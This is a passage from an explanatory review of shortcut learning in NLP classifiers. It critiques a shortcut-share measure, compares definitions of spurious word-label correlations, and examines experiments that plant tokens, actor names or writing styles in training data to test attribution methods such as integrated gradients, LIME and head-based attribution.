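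An earlier set of figures shows how far the share can move for the same type of model. Du and colleagues checked how often the most highly attributed words in BERT were head words, also using a 5% cut-off, for inference examples from MNLI and fact-checking examples from FEVER:

| Words compared | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| Top 2 | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Top 3 | 66.0% | 31.44% |

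With three words, BERT's share on FEVER is less than half its share on CoLA, which is the lowest in the later study. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in whose label they use and may differ in where they apply IG. Still, the gap is a reason to doubt that the range from 57% to 95% is typical of text classification in general.

On MNLI, the word with the highest attribution is a head word in only a quarter of the examples. When it isn't, the word with the second-highest attribution is a head word about 35% of the time. The corresponding figures for FEVER are 11% and 18%. Lower-ranked words therefore contribute a large part of the share, which is somewhat at odds with Du and colleagues' conclusion that models strongly prefer features at the head of the distribution. If they did, we would expect the top word to match most often.

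### Which kinds of cue the predictions match

A high share of shortcut-cued predictions can come from content words (lexicon) or from function words and punctuation (grammar). Bihani and Rayz plot the two kinds separately and report that lexicon-cued predictions are more common on AG News and SST-2, while grammar-cued predictions are more common on Hate and Irony.

The paper's example of a lexicon-cued prediction is an AG News story about the swimmer Michael Phelps winning a gold medal and setting a world record. A person would use the obvious cues in such a story, such as "medal", to recognise it as sports news. This is probably true of many lexicon-cued predictions on AG News. If so, the AG News share is one of the least worrying in the table, even though it is the highest.

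One of their grammar-cued examples, a tweet from the Irony dataset, is harder to interpret because it ends with the hashtag "#sarcasm", which nearly states the label. Pieces of words count as grammar, so a prediction could be grammar-cued because the model split "sarcasm" and relied on the pieces. Hashtags, usernames and unusual spellings are common in tweets, and models often have to split them, so some of the grammar-cued predictions on Hate and Irony may have less to do with grammar than with how the models break up unfamiliar words.

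Bihani and Rayz list TREC with AG News and SST-2 as having more lexicon-cued predictions when they compare the datasets. On the next page, however, they write of DeBERTa that TREC "relies more on grammar-cues" and AG News more often on lexical ones. These statements could both be true if TREC has more lexicon-cued predictions than Hate or Irony but fewer than AG News, or if DeBERTa differs from the other models. A model that gives a lot of attention to question words would produce many grammar-cued predictions. Still, citing TREC as a clear example of either kind would be unwise.

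Classifiers with nearly equal shares can behave quite differently. DeBERTa has almost the same F1 on TREC and AG News (94.06 and 94.99) and almost the same share (95.20% and 96.50%), but the mixture of cues differs. It is also underconfident in many of its TREC predictions, whereas its confidence on AG News matches its accuracy well.

### Shares before and after fine-tuning

If P_sc measures something that models learn from labelled data, fine-tuning should normally raise it. Bihani and Rayz tested this by also making predictions with the pre-trained models without fine-tuning. For some models, the share fell after fine-tuning, especially on CoLA.

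They explain the fall, like CoLA's low share, by the variety of contexts in which its words appear. But fine-tuning can change only the attributions and the predicted labels, not the sentences or their head words, so the variety of contexts cannot be the whole explanation.

The change in predicted labels may be important. A pre-trained model such as BERT has no layer for choosing between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" until somebody adds one, usually with random weights. Bihani and Rayz do not explain how they obtained predictions from the original models, but if they used such a layer, the predictions were close to arbitrary. The model might well have given nearly every sentence the same label. P_sc would then have compared nearly every sentence with the same list of head words, and the share would have been high if that list contained many common words. Fine-tuning could then have lowered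 the share just by making the model use both labels.

Whatever their cause, the falls complicate a simple reading of P_sc. A model that has seen none of CoLA's labels cannot have learned which words go with them. If its share is still higher than the fine-tuned model's, some of what P_sc counts must be present without any learning from the dataset.

Shukla and Modi report a clearer case with Llama-3.1-8B. The original model had no information about the fictitious authors in TOFU and answered about 26% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its share was already between 80% and 85%, depending on which part of the dataset they used. Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised accuracy to between 67% and 71%, but the share only to between 85% and 87.5%. The share rose by 2.5 or 5 points in each of the six comparisons. They sensibly treat the original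 model as a baseline, but by that measure most of the fine-tuned model's share was present before fine-tuning.

Even the small rise may be noise. Every share in their results is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be if each came from 40 predictions. The largest rise, five points, would then be a difference of two predictions.

Measuring the share only before and after fine-tuning also misses how it changes in between. *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (2026) tracks a model's attributions across epochs on a fixed set of texts. It reports that the attributions settle by the time accuracy levels off, or sooner, and that changes in them can reveal a reliance on shortcuts that accuracy on held-out data does not show. Applying P_sc to the same checkpoints would show whether a fall such as the one on CoLA happens at once, when the model starts to use both labels, or gradually, as it learns the task.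 A gradual fall would be better evidence that the model was moving away from shortcuts.

### Two misclassified texts

Bihani and Rayz argue that models rely on these cues so heavily that they make mistakes, even when the cues are genuine. They give two examples of texts containing tokens usually associated with a label other than the correct one.

The first is a Reuters story in AG News about the United States seeking better relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" after President Hugo Chávez won a recall referendum. The correct label is "World", and the model predicted "Business". The word "oil" seems the likely cue, since it appears in both the headline and the first sentence and is common in business news. But the story also contains "President", one of the words that Bihani and Rayz name as a shortcut for world news. If models simply followed shortcuts, these two words would have favoured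 different labels, and we would need a further explanation for why the model chose "Business". Replacing "oil-rich" with "neighbouring" and rerunning the model would at least show whether the phrase affected the prediction.

The second is the TREC question "What do bats eat?", which the model labelled "description" instead of "entity". The "description" label is for questions that ask for a definition or an explanation. Many questions that start with "what" ask for one, including "What are spider veins?", so a model that gave too much weight to the opening word could easily make this mistake. But any three of the question's five tokens include at least one of "what", "do" and "?". If those are all head words for "description", the prediction would count as shortcut-cued whatever the model had used.

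Examples like these show how a shortcut could cause an error, but they would be easy to find even if shortcuts caused none. DeBERTa's F1 on TREC suggests about 30 errors in 500 questions. Since 95.2% of its predictions are shortcut-cued, about 28 or 29 of those errors would be shortcut-cued even if cues and errors were unrelated.

Bihani and Rayz make a broader version of the same argument when they compare AG News with Hate, writing that shortcuts lead to more accurate predictions in AG News and more incorrect ones in Hate. Multiplying T_sc (F1 divided by P_sc) by P_sc gives an F1 of about 62 on Hate and between 94 and 95 on AG News, although the mean shares are within two points of each other. A high share is therefore compatible with both good and bad performance, but the comparison does not show that shortcuts account for the difference in F1, since hate speech may be harder to classify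 than news topics.

A more direct test would compare the error rates of shortcut-cued predictions and other predictions within the same dataset. For DeBERTa on TREC, only 24 predictions are not shortcut-cued. CoLA would be a better dataset for this test, because more than 40% of the predictions there are not shortcut-cued.

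## What a correlation between a word and a label can show

Bihani and Rayz choose the head words for P_sc from label counts, so the list can include genuine cues such as "awesome" as well as shortcuts such as "!". They acknowledge that "President" can be a genuine cue for world news, but their measure does not distinguish such words from shortcuts.

Researchers disagree about whether such a correlation is a flaw. If every word that predicts a label is a shortcut, there is no need to sort the head words into shortcuts and legitimate cues. If only some are, measuring P_sc requires a further test to identify them, and researchers have proposed several.

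### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | x) = 0.5 for every word x. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem and regard any correlation that breaks it as spurious.

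The main example is the word "amazing". A film review that contains it is probably positive, and a company that only wants to sort reviews can use this correlation. But a competent reader would not judge the review by that word alone, since the review might be sarcastic or say "not amazing". The correlation reflects how often reviewers use "amazing" as praise, not how words combine to express an opinion. A test of whether a machine understands language should therefore exclude this correlation.

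They model such correlations as the result of biased selection. Somebody draws texts from a collection that meets the condition, but rejects negative texts containing a certain word with probability r. The fraction of remaining texts with that word that are positive is then 1 / (2 − r), which is 50% with no rejection and 67% if r is 0.5. Collecting more texts in the same way leaves the fraction at 67% and strengthens the evidence that it differs from 50%.

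Gardner and colleagues measure that evidence with a z-statistic:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the fraction of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the fraction expected if the word carries no information about the label. In the invented film reviews used earlier to illustrate LMI, 130 of 200 exclamation marks were in positive reviews (z = 4.2), as were 19 of 20 occurrences of "awesome" (z = 4.0) and 306 of 600 occurrences of "the" (z = 0.5).

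Testing thousands of words will produce some high values by chance, so the paper divides its 1% significance level by the number of words tested. With 2,000 different words, the threshold is about 4.4, and none of the three words reaches it. In a collection ten times as large, with the same vocabulary and percentages, "!" and "awesome" would easily pass. "The" would need roughly 49,000 occurrences to pass.

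A list made with this test can be empty, unlike a list of the top 5% of words by LMI. But like LMI, the z-statistic can't distinguish "awesome" from "!", and its inventors did not intend it to.

They also checked whether models pick up weak correlations. For each label in the inference dataset SNLI, they took the 50 words with the highest z-statistics and the 50 with the lowest, and gave an ALBERT model each word by itself. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words. Many of these words are very common, such as "for" and "to", the top two for the neutral label. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they note, so the effect could differ in full sentences.

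The strict definition works poorly for words whose connection to a label is a fact about the language. Gardner and colleagues make an exception for one such case. In a task about whether a phrase attaches to a verb or a noun, they say that the combination of "have" and "of" is not an artifact, because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have". That is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of English grammar, not on the z-statistic. It is hard to see why they should exempt a correlation because of grammar but not because of a word's meaning, as with "awesome".

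Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against balancing the data until no word predicts a label, which is the remedy the definition suggests. They give a training set of four texts, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because each word occurs once with each label. A model could still memorise the pairs, and would then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs as well would mean adding a copy of each text with the opposite label, which would leave the model nothing to learn.

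They also doubt that complete balance is desirable, because people leave a lot unsaid and readers fill the gaps with defaults. In 2022, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, unless the question was about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. By the same reasoning, "awesome" is a good default clue to praise. They would rather train models on more examples of negation and sarcasm, and let the models decline to answer when a text is unclear.

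In one example, they gave a RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The writer could be pleased or disappointed, but the model could not decline to choose a label, and it predicted "positive" with 99.99% confidence. Integrated gradients and two other attribution methods each placed "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. If that word is on the list for the positive label, P_sc would count this prediction as shortcut-cued. It would also count a positive prediction for "a great film" that relied on "great", though the model misuses the word only in the first case.

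The case against balancing is much weaker when the balancing is partial. Schwartz and Stanovsky concede that partial balancing can remove some spurious correlations and help models generalise. They also make an exception for social biases they want to discourage, such as links between gender and profession, so somebody still has to decide which defaults a model should keep.

### Would changing the word change the label?

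Another way to decide is to ask whether changing the word would change the correct label. *Informativeness and Invariance* uses the sentence "The pizza was amazing". Suppose that 80% of the pizza reviews in a collection are positive and 80% of the sushi reviews are negative. "Pizza" is then informative about the label, but the label is invariant to the word, because "The sushi was amazing" is just as positive. "Amazing" is also informative, but replacing it with "greasy" makes the review negative.

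The paper favors removing correlations like the one for "pizza" because they are the least likely to hold elsewhere. Another group of reviewers might well dislike pizza, but they would probably still use "amazing" as praise.

The same toy example shows how rarely the strict condition would hold. Suppose that half the reviews are positive, and 10% of both the positive and the negative ones use negation, as in "The pizza wasn't disappointing". Negation is then uninformative, but a favourable adjective still indicates a positive review 90% of the time. Both would be uninformative only if half of the reviews used negation. Even then, removing "not" or changing the adjective would reverse the sentiment. A correlation between a word and a label therefore doesn't prove that there is a problem, and a label can depend on a word that isn't correlated with it.

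The weakness of this approach is that no dataset records what the label would have been if the food had been different, so someone has to assume that the kind of food does not affect the sentiment. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise describes invariance tests as changing a property that "an analyst believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* accepts the need for such an assumption and argues that any meaningful definition of a spurious correlation requires knowledge of the task.

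It also acknowledges that invariance treats negation and adjectives alike. The link between "not" and contradiction in inference datasets did much to start this area of research, but the test would not flag it, because the label depends on "not". The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency used by Joshi and colleagues can describe this case. Their measure of a word's spuriousness for a label is one minus its probability of sufficiency, averaged over contexts. "Not" is therefore spurious but often necessary, unlike a director's name, which is irrelevant.

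The distinction matters in training. Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels among inference examples that ended in "!!" and among those that did not. RoBERTa models trained on either group did about equally well on both. The researchers then balanced the labels among examples whose two sentences shared most of their words and among those whose sentences shared few. Models trained on the high-overlap group did poorly on the low-overlap group, especially when the correct label was entailment. Balancing had removed the correlation between overlap and the label, but the two groups still required different skills.

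It is also harder to measure how much a classifier relies on a necessary feature. On examples with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa was 56.2% accurate on those from the HANS test and 93.6% accurate on those from MNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passive sentences, so some of its difficulty may not come from overlap.

Taken literally, though, this definition makes every word spurious, since some context can always change a word's effect. Joshi and colleagues admit this and suggest treating words with high sufficiency as genuine, which requires choosing a cut-off. Estimating the probabilities also requires a person to read and relabel altered texts. A word's relevance to the label can also vary from text to text. A film title is normally irrelevant to sentiment, but not in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

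### Four words under four definitions

The table applies these ideas to four words, assuming each is correlated with the label shown. In the last column, a correlation is spurious if there is no apparent reason for it, a common definition that Schwartz and Stanovsky describe but do not endorse.

| Word and label | Predicts the label by itself | Predicts the label, but changing it would not change the label | Not sufficient for the label | Correlated for no apparent reason |
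|---|---|---|---|---|
| "awesome", positive | Shortcut | Genuine | Depends on the text | Genuine |
| "!", positive | Shortcut | Shortcut | Shortcut (irrelevant) | Probably a shortcut |
| "not", contradiction | Shortcut | Genuine | Shortcut (necessary) | Disputed |
| "President", world news | Shortcut | Usually a shortcut | Shortcut (usually irrelevant) | Genuine |

Only the exclamation mark is classed as a shortcut or probable shortcut in every column. "Awesome" is uncertain in the third column because filling the blank in "This is ___" with it makes the text positive, but adding it to a long complaint, perhaps to praise the soundtrack, does not.

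"President" is difficult for a different reason. A story about President Hugo Chávez is still world news if the word is deleted. But if the whole text is "President resigns", replacing the word with "Chief executive" probably turns it into business news. The word is not sufficient for the "World" label, since a company can also have a president, but it correlates with the label because world news often concerns heads of state.

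### Subtracting shortcuts from the task

Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, avoid judging words one at a time. They choose a set of shortcut features in advance and estimate how much information about the label the rest of the text provides. They train one model on the shortcuts alone and another on the full text, and subtract:

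task-specific information ≈ loss(shortcuts only) − loss(full text)

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With two equally common labels, a model that always gives each label a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the shortcuts reduce this loss to 0.65 and the full text reduces it to 0.20, the task-specific information is 0.45 nats.

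Their basic shortcuts are the proportions of punctuation marks and stopwords in the text. The last column below shows their estimates divided by the largest value possible given the number of labels.

| Dataset | What the classifier decides | Labels | Task-specific information (nats) | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | How two sentences are logically related | 3 | 0.68 | 62% |
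| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 0.43 | 62% |
| Yelp | Sentiment of customer reviews | 2 | 0.41 | 59% |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 2 | 0.31 | 45% |

MNLI requires about 0.25 nats more than IMDB, a difference that Zhu and colleagues emphasise, but its maximum is also higher because it has three labels instead of two. As a percentage of the maximum, the two datasets are equal. The subtraction shows how well the shortcuts can predict the labels, not whether the full model uses them, so it doesn't support their conclusion that models rely more on punctuation and stopwords in QQP than in MNLI.

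Their derivation assumes that the shortcuts and the rest of the text are independent, which is unlikely in practice. If exclamation marks and words of praise are both more common in positive reviews, they will tend to appear in the same reviews. Without this assumption, the subtraction can still be interpreted as the information that the full text adds once the shortcuts are known. The subtraction also requires both models to be good, since a poorly trained full model would make the task appear to contain less information.

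The method does not supply its most important input, the list of shortcuts. Zhu and colleagues left negations such as "no" and "don't" out of their stopwords, and they acknowledge that other stopwords, such as "I" and "you", might matter for some tasks. Of the four words in the earlier table, only "!" contributes to their shortcut features, and it counts only as a punctuation mark. Adding "President" to the list could change the estimate for a news dataset, but researchers cannot tell from the losses whether the word belongs on the list.

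### Sorting the head words

Some tools leave this decision to a person. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that searches a dataset for common word patterns that usually go with one label, and shows them to an expert. In CoLA, a dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, it found a pattern that matches "The men will all leave". Nine of the ten matching sentences in the development set were acceptable, compared with 69% of all the sentences there. The program could find the pattern by counting, but the expert needed to know English to explain why they judged it to be a shortcut: it also matches "The men will all", which is not a grammatical sentence.

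P_sc has no such step. It measures the attributed use of label-correlated words, and whether those words are shortcuts is a separate judgement. Researchers could judge this by labelling each head word as genuine, irrelevant or necessary for the task, then report a share for each group. This seems feasible for most words, since Wang and Culotta's two annotators rarely disagreed. However, a label for "not" would not show whether the model had used it correctly.

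Removing genuine cues from the list would exclude a prediction from P_sc only if the prediction had no other match. A positive prediction that matched both "awesome" and "!" would still count because of the exclamation mark. P_sc would probably fall most on datasets such as AG News and TREC, where topic words and question words are often genuine cues.

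## Experiments with shortcuts planted in the training data

P_sc relies on integrated gradients (IG) to identify the three tokens that contributed most to a prediction. If IG picks the wrong tokens, a better list of head words will not make P_sc accurate. IG's choices are hard to check on ordinary data, because nobody knows which tokens the model used.

Attribution methods can disagree badly, even about the same model and sentence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model and a film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood". One method gave the name the highest score, another gave it the lowest, and IG scored it in between. A developer who suspected the model of judging films by the names in them would not know which method to trust.

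Asking people to mark the words that justify a label is not a reliable way to check an attribution method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that even methods with good scores on automatic tests often miss the words that people mark. The methods may still be right in such cases, because the model may be using different evidence from a person. If a classifier relies on "eastwood", a good attribution method should disagree with the human annotators.

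Researchers can test an attribution method by planting a shortcut. They insert a feature into the training data so that it predicts the label, train a model, and confirm from the model's behaviour that the model depends on the feature. They then know at least part of what the attribution method should find, and can check whether it does.

### Tokens that decide the label

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets: SST-2, the longer film reviews in IMDB, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. They made each dataset 20% larger by adding altered copies of its texts. Each copy contained made-up tokens, and those tokens alone determined its label, whatever the rest of the text said. There were three versions:

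- **Single token.** One made-up token always goes with label 0 and another with label 1.
- **Token in context.** The same two tokens determine the label only if a third made-up token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the label depends on which comes first.

In a blog post also called *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Filippova and Ebert (2022) illustrate the ordered pair with the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". The text "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 (negative) because "zeroa" comes first. With only "zeroa", the text keeps its original positive label. The researchers added single tokens like this to ordinary training texts so that the model could not treat every text with a strange token as a special case.

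They then tested BERT models on test sets in which every text contained the shortcut. Models trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts helped predict the label. Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a standard test would not have exposed any of these shortcuts.

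The checks are very convincing for single tokens and slightly less so for pairs. Every text in the ordered-pair test set contains both tokens, so a model could classify them all correctly by detecting which one comes first and ignoring the other. The training texts that contain only one of the tokens should discourage this, but neither check rules it out. An attribution method that finds only one token of a pair might therefore describe the model correctly.

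### How often attribution methods find the planted tokens

The main score in these experiments is precision@k, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

precision@k = (1 / |D|) · Σ |top_k(x) ∩ planted(x)| / k

The sum runs over all texts x in a test set D. Each text's score is the fraction of its k highest-attribution tokens that are planted. If the top two tokens for an ordered pair are "zeroa" and "charming", the text scores 0.5.

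For BERT on SST-2 with the ordered pair, Filippova and Ebert report 1.00 for Gradient L2, 0.78 for LIME, 0.71 for IG and 0.31 for Gradient x Input. Gradient L2, the simplest of these, uses the L2 norm to measure the overall size of the gradient at the real input. Gradient x Input multiplies the gradient by the token's embedding and adds up the results, which can be positive or negative. LIME deletes or masks random sets of tokens and fits a simple model to the changes in the output.

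The 0.71 for IG comes from a version whose baseline consists of mask tokens, whereas P_sc uses a baseline of zeros. With zeros, IG scored 0.31, the same as Gradient x Input. The full results for BERT also vary a lot between datasets and shortcuts:

| Dataset and shortcut | Gradient L2 | LIME | IG, mask baseline | IG, zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
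| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

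(The LIME column uses a slightly different masking token from the one behind the 0.78 in the blog post.)

Gradient L2 clearly performs best on BERT, but the methods rank differently on other models. Bastings and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text one word at a time. On the LSTM, Gradient L2 scored only about 0.5 on the two-token shortcuts, while IG with the zero baseline scored between 0.67 and 0.95. These results come from a single training run per model, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

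The last column looks very bad for P_sc, but it seems to reflect a specific problem, which is that IG with a zero baseline ranked the planted token last or nearly last when it didn't rank it first. On SST-2, IG ranked this token, which alone decided the label, first in only 29% of texts. Bastings and colleagues report that its average rank was 16th, so it must have averaged about 22nd in the other texts. SST-2 texts are only about 20 tokens long before BERT splits any words. The same arithmetic gives about 255th on IMDB and 55th on the toxicity data, again close to the typical length of a text.

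The likely explanation is how the two papers treat the sign of IG's scores. Bastings and colleagues add up the scores for each token, so a token with a large negative total ranks at the bottom. Bihani and Rayz take the L2 norm, so such a token would probably rank near the top. This choice makes a large difference for plain gradients on BERT, where the norm scores between 0.87 and 1.00 and the mean between 0.34 and 0.46. Bastings and colleagues didn't test IG with a norm, so their figures show that IG can fail badly on an easy problem, but not how often it fails in P_sc.

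### What a faulty ranking does to the share

IG's mistakes can make P_sc too low or too high. In the review "The plot is thin but the cast shines!", "!" is a head word for the positive label. If the classifier relied on the exclamation mark but IG ranked it fourth, P_sc would miss a shortcut-cued prediction. If the classifier ignored it but IG ranked it third, P_sc would wrongly count the prediction.

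Whether these errors raise or lower the reported share depends on how common head words are. Suppose that a perfect method would find a match for 60% of predictions, and that IG picks the right tokens in half of the texts and random ones in the other half. If random tokens produce a match 80% of the time, the reported share is 70%. If they produce one 20% of the time, it is 40%. Random errors therefore move the reported share towards the share that random tokens would give. Errors can also be systematic. A method that favours punctuation, for example, would raise the share on any dataset where punctuation marks are head words.

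P_sc would be less strict than precision@k even if the tokens were ranked perfectly. When the shortcut is a single token, precision@k depends only on the top token, while P_sc always depends on the top three. A prediction based entirely on "shines" can therefore still count because of the second or third token.

The ordered pair also reveals a gap in the word statistics, the other half of P_sc. Because only the order of "zeroa" and "onea" matters, each word appears about equally often with both labels, and its LMI is close to zero. Either word could become a head word only through a chance imbalance. P_sc could therefore miss most of the predictions that BERT makes with this shortcut, even if the attributions were flawless.

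### Actor names in film reviews

Made-up tokens that settle the label every time are an extreme case. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names instead, and made them rare. They cut IMDB reviews down to two sentences and replaced some of the names, so that one "Good" actor, such as Morgan Freeman, appeared in positive reviews and one "Bad" actor, such as Adam Sandler, in negative ones. (They picked the actors arbitrarily.) They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a generative language model from 2019, to classify the reviews, and tested it on the same reviews with different names:

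| Correct label | Accuracy with original name | With Good actor | With Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

When the name pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell by 30 points on positive reviews and 36 on negative ones, an average of 33. The name evidently caused these drops, since nothing else changed.

Each name was in about 0.3% of the training reviews. One passage of the paper gives the frequency as 0.03%, but it also gives the count as 72, which is 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The appendix gives the frequency for 24 reviews as 0.01, but it should be about 0.1%.

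At a frequency of 1%, GPT-2's predictions almost always followed the names. Its accuracy on negative reviews with a Good actor was between 1% and 7%, depending on the actor. Eshuijs and colleagues report a significant effect even at 0.1%, but its size varied between actors. On negative reviews, the names Morgan Freeman and Cate Blanchett each lowered accuracy by about 15 points, while Meryl Streep and Tom Hanks each lowered it by less than one point. They trained only one model per pair of actors, so it is unclear whether the names or the training runs caused the difference.

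They also varied purity, their term for the fraction of a name's appearances that have the associated label. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, accuracy on the misleading cases still fell by 4 points. The drop is small compared with the variation between actors, but it suggests that a shortcut can have an effect even when the training data contain counterexamples, as they nearly always do with natural shortcuts.

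### Tracing the names through the model

Eshuijs and colleagues studied how a name changes GPT-2's output. They ran the model on a review naming the Bad actor and on the same review with a neutral name, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones changed the prediction. Most of the effect passed through a few attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text, in the last layers. These heads carried information from the name to the position where GPT-2 produces its label.

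GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so what it computes at a name depends only on the name and the text before it. If a head takes information about the label directly from that position, it gets much the same information whether the next sentence is praise or complaint. This is why Eshuijs and colleagues describe the model as committing to a label before it has processed the whole input. The heads act at the end of the text, when the rest of the review is available, so "early" refers to the information they use.

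Switching off these heads reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6 and hardly changed accuracy on reviews with their original names. But the heads account for only part of the name's effect. Copying the identified pathway from the Bad-actor run into the neutral run reproduced a little over half of that effect on positive reviews and about two-thirds on negative ones.

They turned this finding into an attribution method called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads whose output strongly favours one label. For each token, it multiplies each selected head's attention to the token by how much the information there would shift the label scores, then adds up the results over these heads.

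The comparison of HTA with IG and LIME used 1,000 positive reviews, each tested once with the Bad actor's name and once with a neutral name. Each method scored the names, and a good method should score the Bad actor higher. AUROC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut name outscores a randomly chosen neutral one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HTA and LIME did about equally well, and both beat IG. HTA also left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold in advance.

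Eshuijs and colleagues designed HTA after studying how GPT-2 processes actors' names, which gave it some advantage in this test, and they say that it may not work as well for other shortcuts. They also warn that HTA can mislead when a model classifies a sentence by its full meaning, because the model may gather that meaning at the final full stop, which would then get a high score. But IG also did worse than HTA and LIME on reviews without planted names. Among the five highest-scoring words in each sentence, HTA and LIME each found 29 words from a list of strongly positive and negative terms, and IG found 16.

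Unlike precision@k, their test also checks for false alarms by scoring a neutral name in the same place, which helps in measuring P_sc. If names always get high attributions, a high score for Adam Sandler is not evidence of a shortcut.

### Style, concepts and missing words

A shortcut can be a category of words rather than a particular word. In addition to planting the word "honestly", Zhou and colleagues began each review with a sentence that gave the place of writing, which was more often a country in reviews with high ratings and more often a city in those with low ratings. The test set shared no countries or cities with the training set, yet BERT's accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 65.0% to 38.1% when the researchers reversed the pattern. BERT had learned something about countries and cities in general, so a list of head words from the training data would not contain the names that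 misled it.

Zhou and colleagues planted writing styles by having a language model rewrite the texts. In the emotion data, it rewrote some comments in the style of Shakespeare and others in the style of Hemingway, in proportions that depended on the label. BERT's accuracy was 73.7% when the test data had the same pattern as the training data and 18.7% when the pattern was reversed. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models were usually less affected by planted shortcuts than BERT, but Llama-3-8B's F1 still fell from 0.57 to 0.20 on the same data. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may have changed the meaning of some comments, but this would not explain why accuracy fell so much when the pattern was reversed.

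In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) similarly planted a style shortcut in SST-2. In the version with the strongest shortcut, 90% of positive sentences were in Gen Z slang and 90% of negative ones were in Shakespearean style. On the combination of label and style with the lowest accuracy, BERT was about 27% accurate, and GPT-2 was close to 0% when used as a generative classifier. A generative classifier picks the label under which the text is most likely.

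P_sc might detect part of a shortcut like this. "Ngl" and "lowkey" would probably become head words for the positive label, and "'tis" and "doth" for the negative one. But a formal style that shows mainly in long, complicated sentences would produce few head words, and the share would not show that the matching words had a style in common.

Shortcuts based on concepts are even harder to detect. *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a classifier whose training data contain glowing reviews of pizza and lasagne. The classifier then labels a complaint about soggy breading and dry meat as positive, apparently because the text is about food. The complaint need not share any food words with the training reviews.

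Zhou and colleagues planted a shortcut in beer reviews. The task was to predict a reviewer's rating of how the beer felt in the mouth, and they added comments on its smell from reviews with the same rating. When they mismatched the two ratings, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 69.5%. A word such as "incredible" is a genuine cue if it describes the feel of the beer and a shortcut if it describes the smell. Its LMI is the same in both cases, so no list of words can separate the two uses.

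A missing word can also be a shortcut. Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of "honestly" with a parameter, λ. At λ = 1, the word appeared in all five-star Yelp reviews, none of the one-star reviews, and some of those in between. At λ = 0.8, they multiplied all these rates by 0.8, which lowered the word's average SHAP attribution for the five-star label from 1.58 to 0.53. Yet if each rating is equally common, 40% of the reviews with "honestly" have five stars at either setting. The word's absence, however, rules out a five-star rating at λ = 1 but not at λ = 0.8. A model could use this absence to predict a low rating, but P_sc would miss the shortcut because it compares only tokens that are in the text.

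### Whether planted shortcuts are easier to find

The usual objection to these experiments is that planted shortcuts are too easy to find. The tokens that Bastings and colleagues used had no previous meaning, appeared in at least a sixth of the training texts, and left no doubt about the label. Natural cues are less clear-cut. In the inference dataset MNLI, the largest effects Ravuru and Srivastava found came from word overlap between the two sentences, and editing the texts to reduce it lowered the probability of entailment by only 11 to 15 percentage points on average. An attribution method could easily find a token that determines the label but miss a cue that only shifts its probability.

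Some recent evidence fits the suspicion that researchers get flattering results when they test a method on something they have just added. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by one known edit to test whether attributions pick out the internal features that the edit affected. SHAP and IG had an AUROC of 0.79 for insertions but 0.51 for removals, barely better than guessing. The weights of a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, scored 0.61 for insertions and 0.50 for removals. This support is only indirect, because the features are internal patterns rather than words and the edits are not shortcuts that the model learned in training.

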